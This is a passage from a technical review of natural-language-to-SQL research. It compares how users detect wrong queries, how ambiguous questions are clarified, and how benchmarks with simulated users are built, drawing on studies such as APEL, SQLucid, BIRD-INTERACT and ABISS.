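Two of the paper's authors also used APEL to create the corrected references. They answered the same kind of questions as the students, discussed their disagreements, and rechecked Spider's query whenever it conflicted with their joint answer. The experts' score of 75% is the share of references that the two authors left unchanged, 179 of 240. If APEL never produced a database that exposed an error, the reference kept that error. The corrections are probably sound, because the authors kept the original query whenever a question was ambiguous, wrote down a reason for each change,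 and got Spider's corresponding author to agree. But independent references would have allowed a fairer comparison between APEL and the experts.

### Where users had to guess

A tiny database doesn't help if the question is ambiguous. One Spider question asks for "the number of friends Kyle has". When the database contained two students called Kyle, participants didn't know whether to count the friends of one or both, and some spent too long guessing. In another question, "houses or apartments with more than 1 room", the condition about rooms could apply to both or only to apartments. APEL treated each choice as a somewhat unreliable report of a single correct answer. Users could comment that a question was ambiguous, but APEL didn't use these comments to update its probabilities.

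The search for informative databases can create such problems. If the real database has only one Kyle, his name is enough to identify him, and the user may never have considered what should happen if there were two. Some distinctions don't matter even in principle. Sorting people by earliest birthday gives the same order as sorting them by oldest age, but APEL found a database in which birthdays and ages contradicted each other, so the two orders differed. No sensible answer could reveal anything about what the user wanted.

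Limiting the number of records doesn't always make a question easy. One task required participants to add 170,115 and 50,456, and others involved averages of nine-digit numbers. Some participants found the work boring and said they wouldn't do it again. Zhong and colleagues suggest a better measure of effort that counts arithmetic and comparisons between tables as well as records.

### Invented tables before APEL

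The idea of showing people altered data predates APEL. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) wanted to train a parser on questions about web tables, but they had only the correct answer to each question, not the query. An exhaustive search found about 25,000 programs per question that gave the right answer, many of them for the wrong reason.

In one table of athletics results, the correct answer to "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" is Thailand. A wrong program that picks the first-place finish with the longest time also returns Thailand. Pasupat and Liang shuffled or resampled the values in each column to create new tables, or "fictitious worlds". In one of them, the last first-place finish is in China but the one with the longest time is in Germany, so the correct and wrong programs give different answers.

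They generated 30 such tables for each question and grouped the programs that gave the same answers on all of them. From the 30, they chose the five tables with the highest expected information gain for people to answer. Their calculation treated all groups as equally likely and assumed that people never make mistakes. If the answers to the five tables sort the groups into sets of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the remaining uncertainty is

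(1/N) ∑ n log n

where N is the total number of groups. It is lowest when the sets are small and numerous. With perfect answers, five tables chosen this way left a single group for 32.7% of questions, compared with 22.6% for five tables chosen at random.

In Pasupat and Liang's test with crowd workers, the workers' answers eliminated every program for 11.3% of 177 questions. For another 9%, they eliminated the correct group of programs but left some wrong ones. For the remaining questions, they removed 92.1% of the wrong programs. Allowing each program one disagreement with the workers reduced the cases with no survivors to 3%, but the answers then removed only 78% of the wrong programs. APEL's softer updating is meant to avoid eliminating correct programs, and because it uses probabilities, there is no need to fix a number of allowed disagreements. APEL also handles several linked tables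 and favors small databases, neither of which Pasupat and Liang tried to do.

### New ways to find and use distinguishing inputs

Recent work has improved the search for distinguishing inputs but has mostly taken people out of the process. *SpotIt* uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. Suppose one query selects ID numbers above 1 and another selects those above 2. The solver treats an ID in the database as an unknown x and finds that the results differ when x = 2, which only the first query returns. If a distinguishing database exists within a chosen number of rows per table, this method is guaranteed to find one, whereas APEL's random search may miss it.

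*SpotIt* compares generated queries with reference queries to check how benchmarks score parsers. When the researchers applied it to ten parsers on BIRD, measured accuracy fell by 11.3–14.2%, because many queries had matched the reference only on BIRD's own data. In one pair about hospital patients, both queries returned 2, although one counted patients and the other counted examinations. They would return different results on a database containing one patient with two examinations.

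Solvers use the formal rules of a schema but have no information about how people usually fill in the data. Kikot, Shulgin and Xu (2026), in *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances*, therefore take a small piece of the real database. They track which rows contributed to each query's result, then sample a few rows until the two queries return different results. One example question is about accounts in East Bohemia, which appears in the database as "east Bohemia". A query with a capital E finds nothing there, but an invented database might contain the capitalised spelling and make the wrong query look right.

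This method has the opposite weakness to invented data. It works only if the two queries give different results on the full database, so it can't distinguish the pets queries if no two students currently share a first name. That doesn't matter when the user needs only a single answer today, and real rows are the better choice in that case, but a query that people will reuse needs invented cases too.

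Kikot and colleagues had a language model, instead of a user, answer the question on the few rows. In one example with two women, only one of whom had a credit card, the model wrongly listed both as card owners in 23% or 35% of attempts, depending on the data format. Kikot and colleagues took a majority vote over three attempts to reduce such errors. Their method clearly beat the alternatives when the parser had sampled only two queries. With more samples, it did about as well as choosing the most common result, and worse than the best alternative.

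*DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the user, in this case with language-model agents. They invent a small database on which the parser's two leading candidate queries return different results, and another agent answers the question by writing a Python program. The system keeps the SQL query whose result is closer to the Python result. On 500 BIRD questions with DeepSeek-V3.2, this method reached 53.4% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for majority voting. Always making the best choice among five candidates would have given 58.8%. With GPT-5, the method reached 51.2%, compared with 50.4% for the next best method.

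These gains are much smaller than the 16 points from APEL's students, but the parsers, questions and numbers of candidates differ too much for a direct comparison. A model that answers in the user's place can catch a faulty join, but if the question has two reasonable readings, even a better model can only guess which one the user meant.

None of these three projects tested its small databases on people who can't read SQL. In *PleaSQLarify* (2026), users compared candidate queries and their outputs in a visual interface, but they needed basic SQL to interpret the clauses. The study used the small test databases common in research. It suggests that future work test whether smaller, informative subsets of a large database would help people tell queries apart by their outputs.

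## How often people catch a wrong query

Restatements, step-by-step explanations and small example databases protect users only if users then reject wrong queries and accept right ones. Most experiments have instead measured related abilities, such as whether people understand an explanation or can fix a query they already know is wrong.

### Understanding, noticing, locating and repairing

A faithful restatement of the wrong pets query is "first names that occur both among cat owners and among dog owners". Users who understand this sentence can work out which names the query will return. To notice the error, they also have to see that the sentence differs from their question. Locating the error means pointing to the comparison of first names, and repairing it means getting a query that compares student numbers instead.

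People may fully understand a sentence that describes a query without considering that two students could share a name. They may also notice that a total is far too high without knowing why. With a language model's help, people can even repair a query they don't understand.

Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, tested both repair and understanding. They gave 16 people, eight of whom had less than a year's experience of SQL, difficult queries to debug, with up to 20 minutes for each. Participants could use ChatGPT for three of the four tasks. With ChatGPT available, they finished 32 queries and got 23 right (72%), but only 14 of their 24 answers to comprehension questions were correct (58%). Not everyone answered the questions, so the two percentages don't cover the same attempts, but a correct repair did not guarantee understanding.

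People who could use ChatGPT to repair a faulty query produced a correct one in only 23 of 43 attempts (53%), although GPT-5.4 reached 90–100% accuracy when the researchers gave it the faulty queries directly. Participants rarely gave ChatGPT all the information it needed. Only five of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL included the full query, the task and the schema. Some participants held information back on purpose so that they could do the thinking themselves, and one asked for "just a small hint".

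Participants knew that every query contained an error, so the study can't show how often they would have noticed one.

### When people without SQL judge queries

To measure how often people catch wrong queries, researchers have to show them both right and wrong queries and record which ones they accept. The annotators who judged DidYouMean's restatements caught 45% of the wrong programs and rejected 6% of the right ones. Elgohary, Hosseini and Hassan Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, got a very different result from ten crowd workers who didn't know SQL. Each worker saw a Spider question, a step-by-step explanation of a query, and an overview of the database with the first two rows of each table. The worker decided whether the query answered the question and, if not, wrote what to change.

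Of the 5,409 queries, 427 matched the reference, and workers accepted 96.4% of these. They also accepted 279 queries that didn't match, but the researchers examined those and found that 95.5% were right. One specified a price between 10 and 20, while the reference specified at least 10 and at most 20. The workers therefore accepted about 13 of roughly 4,700 wrong queries and caught more than 99%. When these workers accepted a query, the odds that it was right rose by a factor of more than 300, compared with 1.7 for DidYouMean's annotators.

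The explanations account for part of the difference. Elgohary and colleagues generated theirs from templates, so a wrong column name appeared in the text, whereas DidYouMean's explanations came from a neural network and sometimes obscured the error. Many of the errors were also easy to spot. One query returned addresses when the question asked for the names of locations, and most fixes required changing only a single word or symbol, usually a table or column name.

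The workers' situation was also unusual. Nearly nine in ten of the queries were wrong, so they had good reason to look for errors. They were paid by the hour and took about six minutes per query, including the time to write a correction. After each batch of about 500, the researchers checked a sample of each worker's answers, dropped anyone whose work was inaccurate, and had all of that person's work redone. The 99% therefore comes from a supervised team, and a first-time user would probably do worse. Still, people who can't read SQL can judge queries very well when the explanation is faithful and they take their time.

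Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, surveyed marketing and sales professionals and found that they often missed flaws in AI-generated analyses of marketing data, including flaws serious enough to affect business decisions. Participants were given plain-language explanations of the code, warned repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes, and asked to find the errors. Many of the serious flaws they missed took no technical knowledge to recognise. One possible reason is that people have to judge a choice of method on its merits and can't simply check it against the words of the question, as they can with a column.

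### Repairing queries with four interfaces

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, give a fuller account of the experiment that found no significant advantage for DIY, SQLVis or MISP over editing SQL directly. They recruited 26 people at a university. Nine were novices who had never used SQL or had only seen it, ten knew the basics, and seven were experienced. The queries were real mistakes that three parsers had made on Spider questions, excluding the "extra hard" questions. For each query, the software picked one of the four conditions at random. Participants had 45 minutes and completed an average of 22 tasks.

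| Condition | What it offers | Correct repairs | Time per correct repair | Ranked most useful by | Ranked least useful by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | The SQL and its result | 55% | 110 s | 7 | 6 |
| DIY | Steps in English, results on sample data, drop-down menus | 56% | 111 s | 13 | 0 |
| SQLVis | A graph of the query | 60% | 116 s | 5 | 4 |
| MISP | A dialogue about the query | 53% | 129 s | 1 | 16 |

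Chance could easily explain the differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and in time (p = 0.52). The tools made no significant difference to accuracy at any level of difficulty either:

| Correct repairs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 64% | 64% | 21% |
| DIY | 71% | 64% | 36% |
| SQLVis | 79% | 71% | 36% |
| MISP | 79% | 50% | 29% |

Every figure in this second table is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that each rests on only 14 tasks. If so, DIY's 15-point lead over direct editing on hard queries amounts to two tasks. The study is too small to rule out a useful benefit, but it shows that most people failed on hard queries whichever tool they used. On easy queries, the tools slowed people down. Direct editing took 32 seconds, compared with 56 for DIY, 79 for SQLVis and 96 for MISP (p = 0.04).

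Participants' opinions differed much more than their results. Half ranked DIY first and nobody ranked it last. Most found it effective for finding errors, and one said the short sentences finally made a long question clear. But half thought it wasn't useful for fixing them, partly because its menus couldn't add or remove clauses. Participants disliked MISP because it often misunderstood them and sometimes introduced new errors. When one person asked it to change a selected column, it also changed a column in a join.

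The paper also concludes that people do better with errors confined to one part of the query. One table supports this, with 61% of repairs correct for a wrong value and 60% for a wrong condition. But another table gives an average of 33% for both, so the conclusion is shaky.

All the queries were wrong, so the experiment can't show how often people reject correct ones. Distrusting every query would not have hurt a participant's results, but in ordinary use it would lead them to spoil correct queries.

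The experiment by Ning and colleagues doesn't directly measure how often people notice an error, because it counts people who noticed one but couldn't fix it the same as people who changed the wrong thing. Ning and colleagues also discarded tasks in which the participant clicked "Next" without changing anything, less than 10% of the total. Someone who believed a wrong query was right would have done the same, so discarding these tasks may have removed the clearest cases of undetected errors.

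The researchers also counted a task as direct editing when participants ignored the tool on offer and edited the SQL themselves. Novices used DIY in 86% of the tasks that offered it and SQLVis in 88%, but experienced users used them in 53% and 43%. Every group used MISP less than half the time. At these rates, tasks with an ignored tool would make up about half of all the tasks counted as direct editing. Experienced users did a large share of these tasks, which probably raised the score for direct editing and made the tools look less helpful than they were.

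### Why SQLucid did better

SQLucid's advantage over DIY and MISP is consistent with Ning and colleagues' result, because SQLucid could be better than DIY even if DIY is no better than direct editing. Ning and colleagues compared the older tools with direct editing, while Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with the older tools. The SQLucid study didn't test direct editing, which would hardly have been an option for the half of its participants who had never used SQL.

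The two studies' accuracy figures also measure different things. Ning and colleagues' participants always started with a wrong query, so the 56% for DIY is the share of wrong queries they fixed. In the SQLucid study, about half of the first queries were already right. If DIY's users there had fixed 56% of the wrong queries and left the right ones alone, about 77% of their final queries would have been correct. The actual figure was 67%, perhaps because they had much less time per task and a quarter of the tasks were "extra hard".

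Most of SQLucid's advantage over DIY came from difficult tasks. Each participant had two tasks at each level with each tool:

| Correct tasks, out of 2 | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLucid | 1.62 | 1.48 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| DIY | 1.40 | 1.19 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| MISP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Correcting an easy query often takes only a different column or value, which people can choose from DIY's menus. Harder queries tend to be missing a condition or join, which SQLucid lets people add in English. The most likely explanation for the two results is therefore that SQLucid made errors easier to repair. It may also have made them easier to notice, but neither study measured that separately.

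### Faster answers and misplaced confidence

Ipeirotis and Zheng measured the whole task, from question to final answer, when they compared a parser with hand-written SQL among 20 people who knew SQL:

| | With the parser | SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 46% | 64% |
| Easy tasks | 42.5% | 65% |
| Medium tasks | 55% | 77.5% |
| Hard tasks | 40% | 50% |
| Average time per task | 418 s | 629 s |
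| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

After adjustment for a few very slow tasks, the parser cut the time per query by 31% (p = 0.03). Accuracy was 18 percentage points lower with the parser, but this difference is less certain (p = 0.08), and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 39 points to a gain of two. Excluding the session in which the parser kept timing out reduces the gap to 14 points. The two groups produced correct answers at about the same hourly rate.

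Ipeirotis and Zheng suggest that the parser saves time by writing the query but leaves the user to check it. This would also fit Ning and colleagues' finding that the repair tools saved no time, since all of their participants started from a machine-written query.

The experiment doesn't show what non-experts would do, because its participants could read and edit the generated SQL, and each task came with a hint that named the relevant columns and operations. People who don't know SQL couldn't check queries this way, so they might accept more wrong answers. They might also gain more from a parser, because they have no other way to get an answer. The 46% also doesn't measure how well the SQL users checked. The researchers had no record of the parser's first query for each task, so the figure could result from a poor parser with careful users or a good parser with careless ones.

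Participants' positive remarks didn't reliably predict a correct answer with either interface, but participants were more often wrong on tasks where they voiced confusion. Parser users got 31% of those tasks right, compared with 67% of their other tasks. For people who wrote SQL by hand, the figures were 57% and 88%. These comparisons are only suggestive because they come from just 11 people. Still, it might help if an interface treated a user's doubts as a reason to check again, but didn't assume an answer was correct because the user seemed satisfied.

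Confidence ratings for a whole tool are even less useful for judging a single query. Confidence followed accuracy across tools, with SQLucid's users highest on both and MISP's lowest. But DIY's users rated their confidence at 5.3 out of 7 even though a third of their completed queries were wrong. Tian and colleagues didn't ask people which queries they were sure about, so the ratings can't show whether anyone felt less sure of the wrong ones. Several participants wanted the system to show its own confidence in each step so they would know which steps to check.

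### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in who took part, how many of the queries were wrong, and what counted as success:

| Study | Participants | Wrong queries | What people saw | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme | 8 crowd workers | 67% | One sentence from a neural network | Caught 45% of wrong programs, rejected 6% of right ones |
| Elgohary and colleagues | 10 screened crowd workers without SQL | About 87% | Steps from templates, sample rows | Caught over 99% of wrong queries, rejected about 4% of right ones |
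| Eyal and colleagues | 4 software engineers | 50% | QPL code | Caught 53% of wrong queries, rejected 21% of right ones |
| Berant and colleagues | 35 crowd workers | No right candidate in 44% of trials | Seven candidates with sentences and highlights | Right choice, including "None", in 78% of trials |
| Zhong and colleagues | 11 students without SQL | Parser's first choice wrong for 41% of questions | Small databases and possible outputs | Right output chosen 72% of the time |
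| Tian and colleagues | 30 university members, 15 without SQL | About half at the start | SQLucid's editable steps and highlighted data | 85% of completed tasks correct |
| Ning and colleagues | 26 university members, 9 novices | All | SQL, with or without a repair tool | 53–60% of repairs correct |
| Sullivan and colleagues | 16 people, 8 SQL beginners | All | SQL, with ChatGPT for most tasks | 65% of finished repairs correct |
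| Ipeirotis and Zheng | 20 SQL users, 10 with the parser | Unknown | Editable SQL and its result | 46% of final answers correct with the parser |

Only the top three rows give both a detection rate and a mistaken rejection rate for single queries, and the engineers in the third row were reading code. The evidence on people who see only an English explanation comes from 18 crowd workers, with two detection rates, 45% and over 99%. Averaging them would be misleading, because careful people can reach the higher rate when explanations are faithful and errors are obvious, but detection can fall to the lower rate when the explanation may hide the error.

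In both of those studies, most of the queries were wrong. People who use a good parser will mostly see right ones.

### When most queries are right

If 100 of 1,000 queries are wrong and users judge them as accurately as DidYouMean's annotators did, checking would cut the error rate from 10% to about 6%. However, slightly more than half of the queries that users reject would be correct.

In general, if w is the share of queries that are wrong, d the detection rate and m the mistaken rejection rate, then

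share of accepted queries that are wrong = w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − m)]

share of rejected queries that are right = (1 − w)m / [(1 − w)m + wd]

With the same two rates, the results change with the quality of the parser:

| Wrong queries per 1,000 | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Error rate after checking | Rejected queries that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 134 | 42 | 20% | 24% |
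| 100 | 45 | 55 | 6% | 55% |
| 20 | 9 | 59 | 1.2% | 87% |

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the loss of a right one. If 300 of the 1,000 queries are wrong, users stop about three wrong answers for every right one they block. If only 20 are wrong, users block more than six right answers for every wrong one they stop, so checking makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as the loss of a right one. This comparison leaves out the time users spend reading 1,000 restatements. Losing a right answer may do little harm if the user just rephrases the question.

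More careful users would change these figures a lot. If users were as accurate as Elgohary and colleagues' workers, they would catch nearly all of the 100 wrong queries and reject about 32 of the 900 right ones, so only a quarter of the queries they rejected would be right. But if only 20 of the 1,000 queries were wrong, even these workers would reject more right queries than wrong ones.

These figures are only illustrative. DidYouMean's annotators mistakenly rejected two of 33 correct programs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%, or between about 7 and 180 mistaken rejections among 900 correct queries. The rates also describe the majority view of three annotators on programs the parser was unsure about. A single user might do worse, and errors that a parser makes with high confidence might be harder or easier to spot. People may also check less carefully after seeing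 many correct answers in a row, which would lower both the detection rate and the mistaken rejection rate.

Ipeirotis and Zheng propose an experiment that would give better figures, in which researchers mix wrong but believable queries with the others and count how many of the wrong ones users catch. For the experiment to be realistic, most of the queries would have to be right, so it would need many judgements. If users mistakenly reject about 6% of right queries, measuring that rate to within two points takes roughly 540 right queries. If 10% of all the queries were wrong, the experiment would include only 60 wrong ones, and its estimate of the detection rate could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

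## Ambiguous questions and what a clarification can settle

In detection rates, a query counts as wrong if it doesn't match the question. But some questions allow more than one correct query. The system then has to find out which one the user wants, and sometimes the user hasn't decided.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail

A question is ambiguous if its words have two or more readings that lead to different queries. A vague term, such as "elderly" or "recent", has no sharp boundary. A question is underspecified if it leaves out a detail that the query needs, such as whether two customers with equal revenue share a rank.

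All three are ambiguous under the formal definition in the opening section, because each allows several non-equivalent queries, but they need different clarification questions. When a sentence has two readings, the system can list both. For "elderly" it has to ask for an age, and for ties it has to ask about something the user never mentioned.

A parser's confidence is a poor guide to whether a question has a second reading. A parser can be unsure about a clear question. If it gives the two pets queries probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the doubt comes from the parser, since hardly anyone would want the wrong query. A parser can also consistently choose one reading of an ambiguous question. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) includes the example "Show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire", where the contract type may apply to both groups or only to the editors. When the language model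 Llama 3 got at least one reading of such a question right, it chose "both groups" more than 97% of the time.

Researchers don't agree on the terms. Saparina and Lapata call a question vague if it could refer to different things in the database. For example, "who" in "Who issued CD Special?" could mean a bank, a branch or both. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "required experience" in a database with one column for minimum years and another for preferred years. Saparina and Lapata leave missing values and output format out of their definition, but *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes missing values, ties and the number of decimal places.

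Estimates of how common the problem is vary just as widely. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) cites one finding that up to 87% of queries on a Stack Exchange database are underspecified, and another that 11% of queries have ambiguous column names.

### What users can answer without knowing the schema

These examples come from *ABISS*, Huo and colleagues, and Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*:

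| Request | What is open | What the user needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| "List the emails of the students of the 'database' course" | Personal or institutional addresses | A plain description of the two columns |
| "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas" | Whether the price applies to the spas too | Only their own intention |
| "Find elderly people" | The minimum age | A threshold, which they may not have |
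| "Show top customers with ranks of revenue" | Whether tied customers share a rank | To know that ties can occur |
| "Count users by region" | What to do with users who have no region | To know that some regions are missing |

Users can settle the first two if the system asks in ordinary words. Most could choose between students' private and university email addresses, but few could choose between `personal_email` and `institutional_email` from the table and column names alone. For ties and missing values, the system has to supply a fact about the data first. Anyone can answer "Should I leave out the 40 users with no region?", but not everyone can answer a question about how to handle NULL, the database's marker for a missing value.

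Yin and colleagues' system, AIR, looks for a second reading of the question, runs a query for each reading, and asks the user only if the results differ. For the wellness request, it offers one reading in which both kinds of place cost $150, with two results, and another that includes every day spa regardless of price, with six. Even someone who had never thought about the grammar could see from this how the readings differ. However, like Kikot and colleagues' method, AIR can't detect a difference that doesn't show up in the current data.

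Some ambiguities should be settled by an organization's conventions rather than the user's preference. *ABISS* describes a university that officially defines student performance in two ways, as an average grade and as an average weighted by course credits. A user who wants the top five students can pick one definition, but may not know which the university expects. By contrast, to answer "List the students in my department", the system needs only the department's name, which the user knows.

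### Questions with more than one right query

Most test collections pair each question with a single reference query, so they can't show whether a parser detects a second reading. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore built AmbiQT, with over 3,000 questions that each have two valid queries. They kept Spider's questions and changed the databases. In most cases, they replaced a column or table with two that had similar names, such as two tables that could both hold singers. In some others, they copied a column into a new table, so that one valid query joined the two tables and the other used only the original. In the rest, they added a table of stored totals and averages, so that the average weight of each type of pet, for example, could come from the individual weights or from a stored average.

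It isn't clear that users should have to resolve all of these ambiguities. Saparina and Lapata object that copying and renaming tables duplicates information and makes the databases unrealistic. If two tables hold the same singers, counting the singers in either gives the same answer, so the system doesn't need to ask which table the user meant. If a stored average is out of date, it will differ from one calculated from the current data, but the person who maintains the database is better placed than the user to choose between them.

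AMBROSIA has 1,277 ambiguous questions, each with two or three correct queries. The ambiguity comes mostly from the English wording. A language model generated the databases, and people wrote the questions and a clear version of each reading. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could ask for a separate list for each gym or for the activities that all the gyms have in common. Both readings make sense only if the gyms share at least one activity, so Saparina and Lapata made sure that each database had such an overlap. They also ran the queries to check that the readings gave different, non-empty results.

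The early scores on both collections are now out of date. In 2023, ChatGPT's five best attempts included both valid queries for 23% of AmbiQT's column questions and 9% of its questions with stored totals or averages. Most parsers tested produced five slight variations on one query. In 2024, the best model on AMBROSIA produced 31% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions, compared with about 65% for clear ones. It found every reading of only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions.

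By October 2026, Yin and colleagues could cite a figure of 82% for ambiguous questions from IntentRL, which its developers had trained on other AMBROSIA questions. But IntentRL always writes five queries, even for a clear question. In a test where 70% of the questions were clear, it returned more distinct results than there were correct readings for 76% of questions, compared with 33% for AIR. In an interactive system, those extra results could give users needless choices.

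### Dialogues with missing information

After finding the possible readings of a question, a system must still get an answer from the user and write the right query. Huo and colleagues built BIRD-INTERACT to test this whole process. Twelve trained annotators removed information from 600 clear tasks, leaving about four gaps in each. Some gaps are in the request, such as "elderly people" without an age, and others are in the database's documentation. In one task, the user wants to know which items "need urgent care". The system has to learn that this means ranking them by a score called AVS, and then ask how AVS is defined, because that definition is also missing.

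For each gap in a request, the annotators recorded the fragment of the reference SQL that fills it, such as `age > 80` for "elderly people". A simulated user answers the system's questions in two stages. First, a language model decides whether the question concerns a marked gap, some other part of the reference query, or something the user shouldn't reveal, such as the whole solution. It then turns the relevant fragment into an ordinary sentence or refuses to answer.

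Huo and colleagues tested seven models in two settings. In one, the system could ask up to three more questions than there were gaps, and then had to write the query. In the other, it could also explore the database and try out queries, within a budget. Each task had a follow-up request, which the system received only if it got the first request right.

| Setting | First request right | Both requests right |
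|---|---|---|
| Fixed conversation | 14.5% (GPT-5) to 25.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 8.3% to 16.3% |
| Free exploration | 13.3% (Qwen-3-Coder) to 29.2% (GPT-5) | 4.2% to 17.0% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what the best systems can do now. The scores also cover tasks that change the database. On requests that only analyse data, the best score for the first request was 19%.

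The systems seem to have failed mainly because they asked too few questions. They asked for clarification about once per task, although there were about four gaps. Huo and colleagues examined 50 failures and attributed more than 80% to gaps the system had not fully resolved. GPT-5 also did much better in the fixed conversation, when it was given the clarification dialogues of two other models and only had to write the SQL.

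### Wrong queries after useful answers

*ABISS*, from July 2026, covers clear, ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Three language models generated questions of each type for existing BIRD and Spider databases. Each ambiguous question came with two hidden explanations of what the user meant and a reference query for each. The models then voted as a panel on which questions to keep. If most of them wrote the reference query for an interpretation without seeing its explanation, the panel discarded that interpretation as too obvious.

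The same three models simulate the user. They vote on whether the system's question addresses the real problem, and if it does, they use the hidden explanation to answer in the style of the original question. For "List recent courses", the answer might be "the ones from last semester". The system can ask up to three questions.

Eight open models took the test, including the three from the panel. Some runs gave them the true type of each question, such as "vague term" or "unclear scope". In others, they relied on their own diagnosis or received only a general description of clear, ambiguous and unanswerable questions. The averages were:

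| | True type given | Own diagnosis | General description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about an ambiguous question | 99.5% | 40.9% | 66.9% |
| Ambiguous questions right, BIRD | 32.3% | 17.6% | 21.1% |
| Ambiguous questions right, Spider | 39.8% | 22.6% | 26.7% |
| Clear questions right, BIRD | 44.9% | 45.0% | 44.6% |
| Clear questions right, Spider | 49.9% | 49.6% | 48.8% |

When the systems misdiagnosed the type of a question, they often didn't ask for clarification. But even when they had the correct type and almost always asked, they failed on most ambiguous questions. In those runs, 94% of their clarifying questions addressed the real problem. After a useful answer, they gave a final response at their next turn 81% of the time. That figure only measures how often they stopped asking, and most of their final queries were wrong.

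Ambiguity does not explain all of this failure, because the same models got only 45–50% of clear questions right. With the true type, they scored 10 to 13 percentage points lower on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. That gap is a better rough estimate of how much ambiguity still lowers accuracy than the full failure rate of 60–68%, although the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Errors in the reference queries probably lowered the scores too. When two experts checked a small sample of the BIRD questions, they judged only 75% of the reference SQL correct.

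Huo and colleagues mostly saw systems ask too little, while *ABISS* also shows what happens when systems ask enough. An answer such as "only the editors" removes the ambiguity, but the system still has to put the condition in the right part of the query. A user who has just answered a question may assume the system placed it correctly, so the new query needs checking like any other.

### Simulated users know too much

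The simulated user in BIRD-INTERACT has access to the correct query. If the system asks what "elderly" means, the simulated user can immediately answer "over 80" because that number is in the SQL. A real user might say "anyone who should get a flu jab", or might want to see how many people each cutoff would include. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with only a vague goal, but defend their design as a way to make the evaluation reliable.

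The design may also reward questions that ordinary users couldn't answer. Among their examples of effective communication, Huo and colleagues quote a system that detected different formats in the columns `recvDay` and `beginDay` and asked the user to confirm how the dates were stored. The reference query can reveal the answer, but someone who doesn't know the schema wouldn't know it. A system that learned to ask such questions could score well in the test but leave real users unable to respond.

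For these reasons, the scores probably overstate how much clarification would help non-experts. However, a real user may volunteer more than the system asked for, while the simulated user gives only the relevant fragment, which creates some bias in the other direction.

In the first of two tests of their simulated user, Huo and colleagues wrote 2,100 questions for it, including attempts to extract the solution. Claude Haiku 4.5, playing the user, handled 33% of the improper questions acceptably with a simple prompt and 95% with the two-stage method, as graded by another language model. This is good evidence that the method prevents leaks, but it doesn't show that the proper answers resemble what people would say.

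They also had human experts take the user's place with all seven systems on 100 tasks. The systems' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.84 with their success rates with the two-stage simulator running on GPT-4o, and at 0.61 with their success rates with a simpler simulator. With only seven systems, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.98, so the two-stage simulator's advantage is uncertain. A high correlation also means only that systems that did well with the experts tended to do well with the simulator. The study didn't include people who don't know SQL, and the systems could have done much worse with them than with either the experts or the simulator.

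For *ABISS*, two experts reviewed 221 answers from simulated users. They judged whether each answer was acceptable, but had no answers from real users to compare it with. They found that 96% were faithful to the hidden information and 98% leaked nothing they shouldn't, but only 71% had a realistic style. The simulation also does not model people who give vague or mistaken answers or change their minds.

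## Deciding when to ask the user, and what to ask

When a system has doubts about a query, it can ask the user or go ahead and answer. A question takes the user's time, and the reply may not help. A system should therefore ask only when the loss it can expect to avoid is greater than the cost of asking:

L × (p − q) > c

Here L is the loss from a wrong query and c is the loss from asking a question. The query is wrong with probability p if the system doesn't ask, and with probability q, on average, after the user replies.

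Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong query wastes ten minutes of the user's time, answering a question takes one minute, and the query has a 30% chance of being wrong.

| | Reliable reply | Unreliable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error before asking | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of error after the reply | 15% | 25% |
| Expected loss avoided | 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 minutes | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 minutes |
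| Gain after the cost of asking | +0.5 minutes | −0.5 minutes |

If an error does ten times as much harm as a question, asking is worthwhile only when it lowers the chance of error by more than ten percentage points. That is impossible if the chance is already below 10%. Even at 30%, a question may not be worthwhile, because the user may misunderstand it or not know the answer. If a wrong figure in a financial report did a thousand times as much harm as a question, any reduction of more than 0.1 points would be enough.

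Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever the parser's confidence falls below a threshold. That rule depends on p but not on q.

### Estimating the chance of error

A neural parser writes a query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. A system can combine these probabilities into a confidence score for the whole query in different ways, such as taking their mean or their minimum. Suppose 19 of a query's 20 tokens have a probability of 0.99, and one, perhaps in a column name, has 0.4. The mean is 0.96, which looks safe, but the minimum is 0.4. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, found that the mean gave poorly calibrated confidence for whole queries, and they favour the minimum.

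Another method is to generate several queries and count how many agree. APEL did this by grouping Codex's samples and using each group's share as its starting probability. But the queries will also agree if the parser misreads the question the same way every time. Llama 3, for example, nearly always applied "on a work-for-hire" to both groups in the question.

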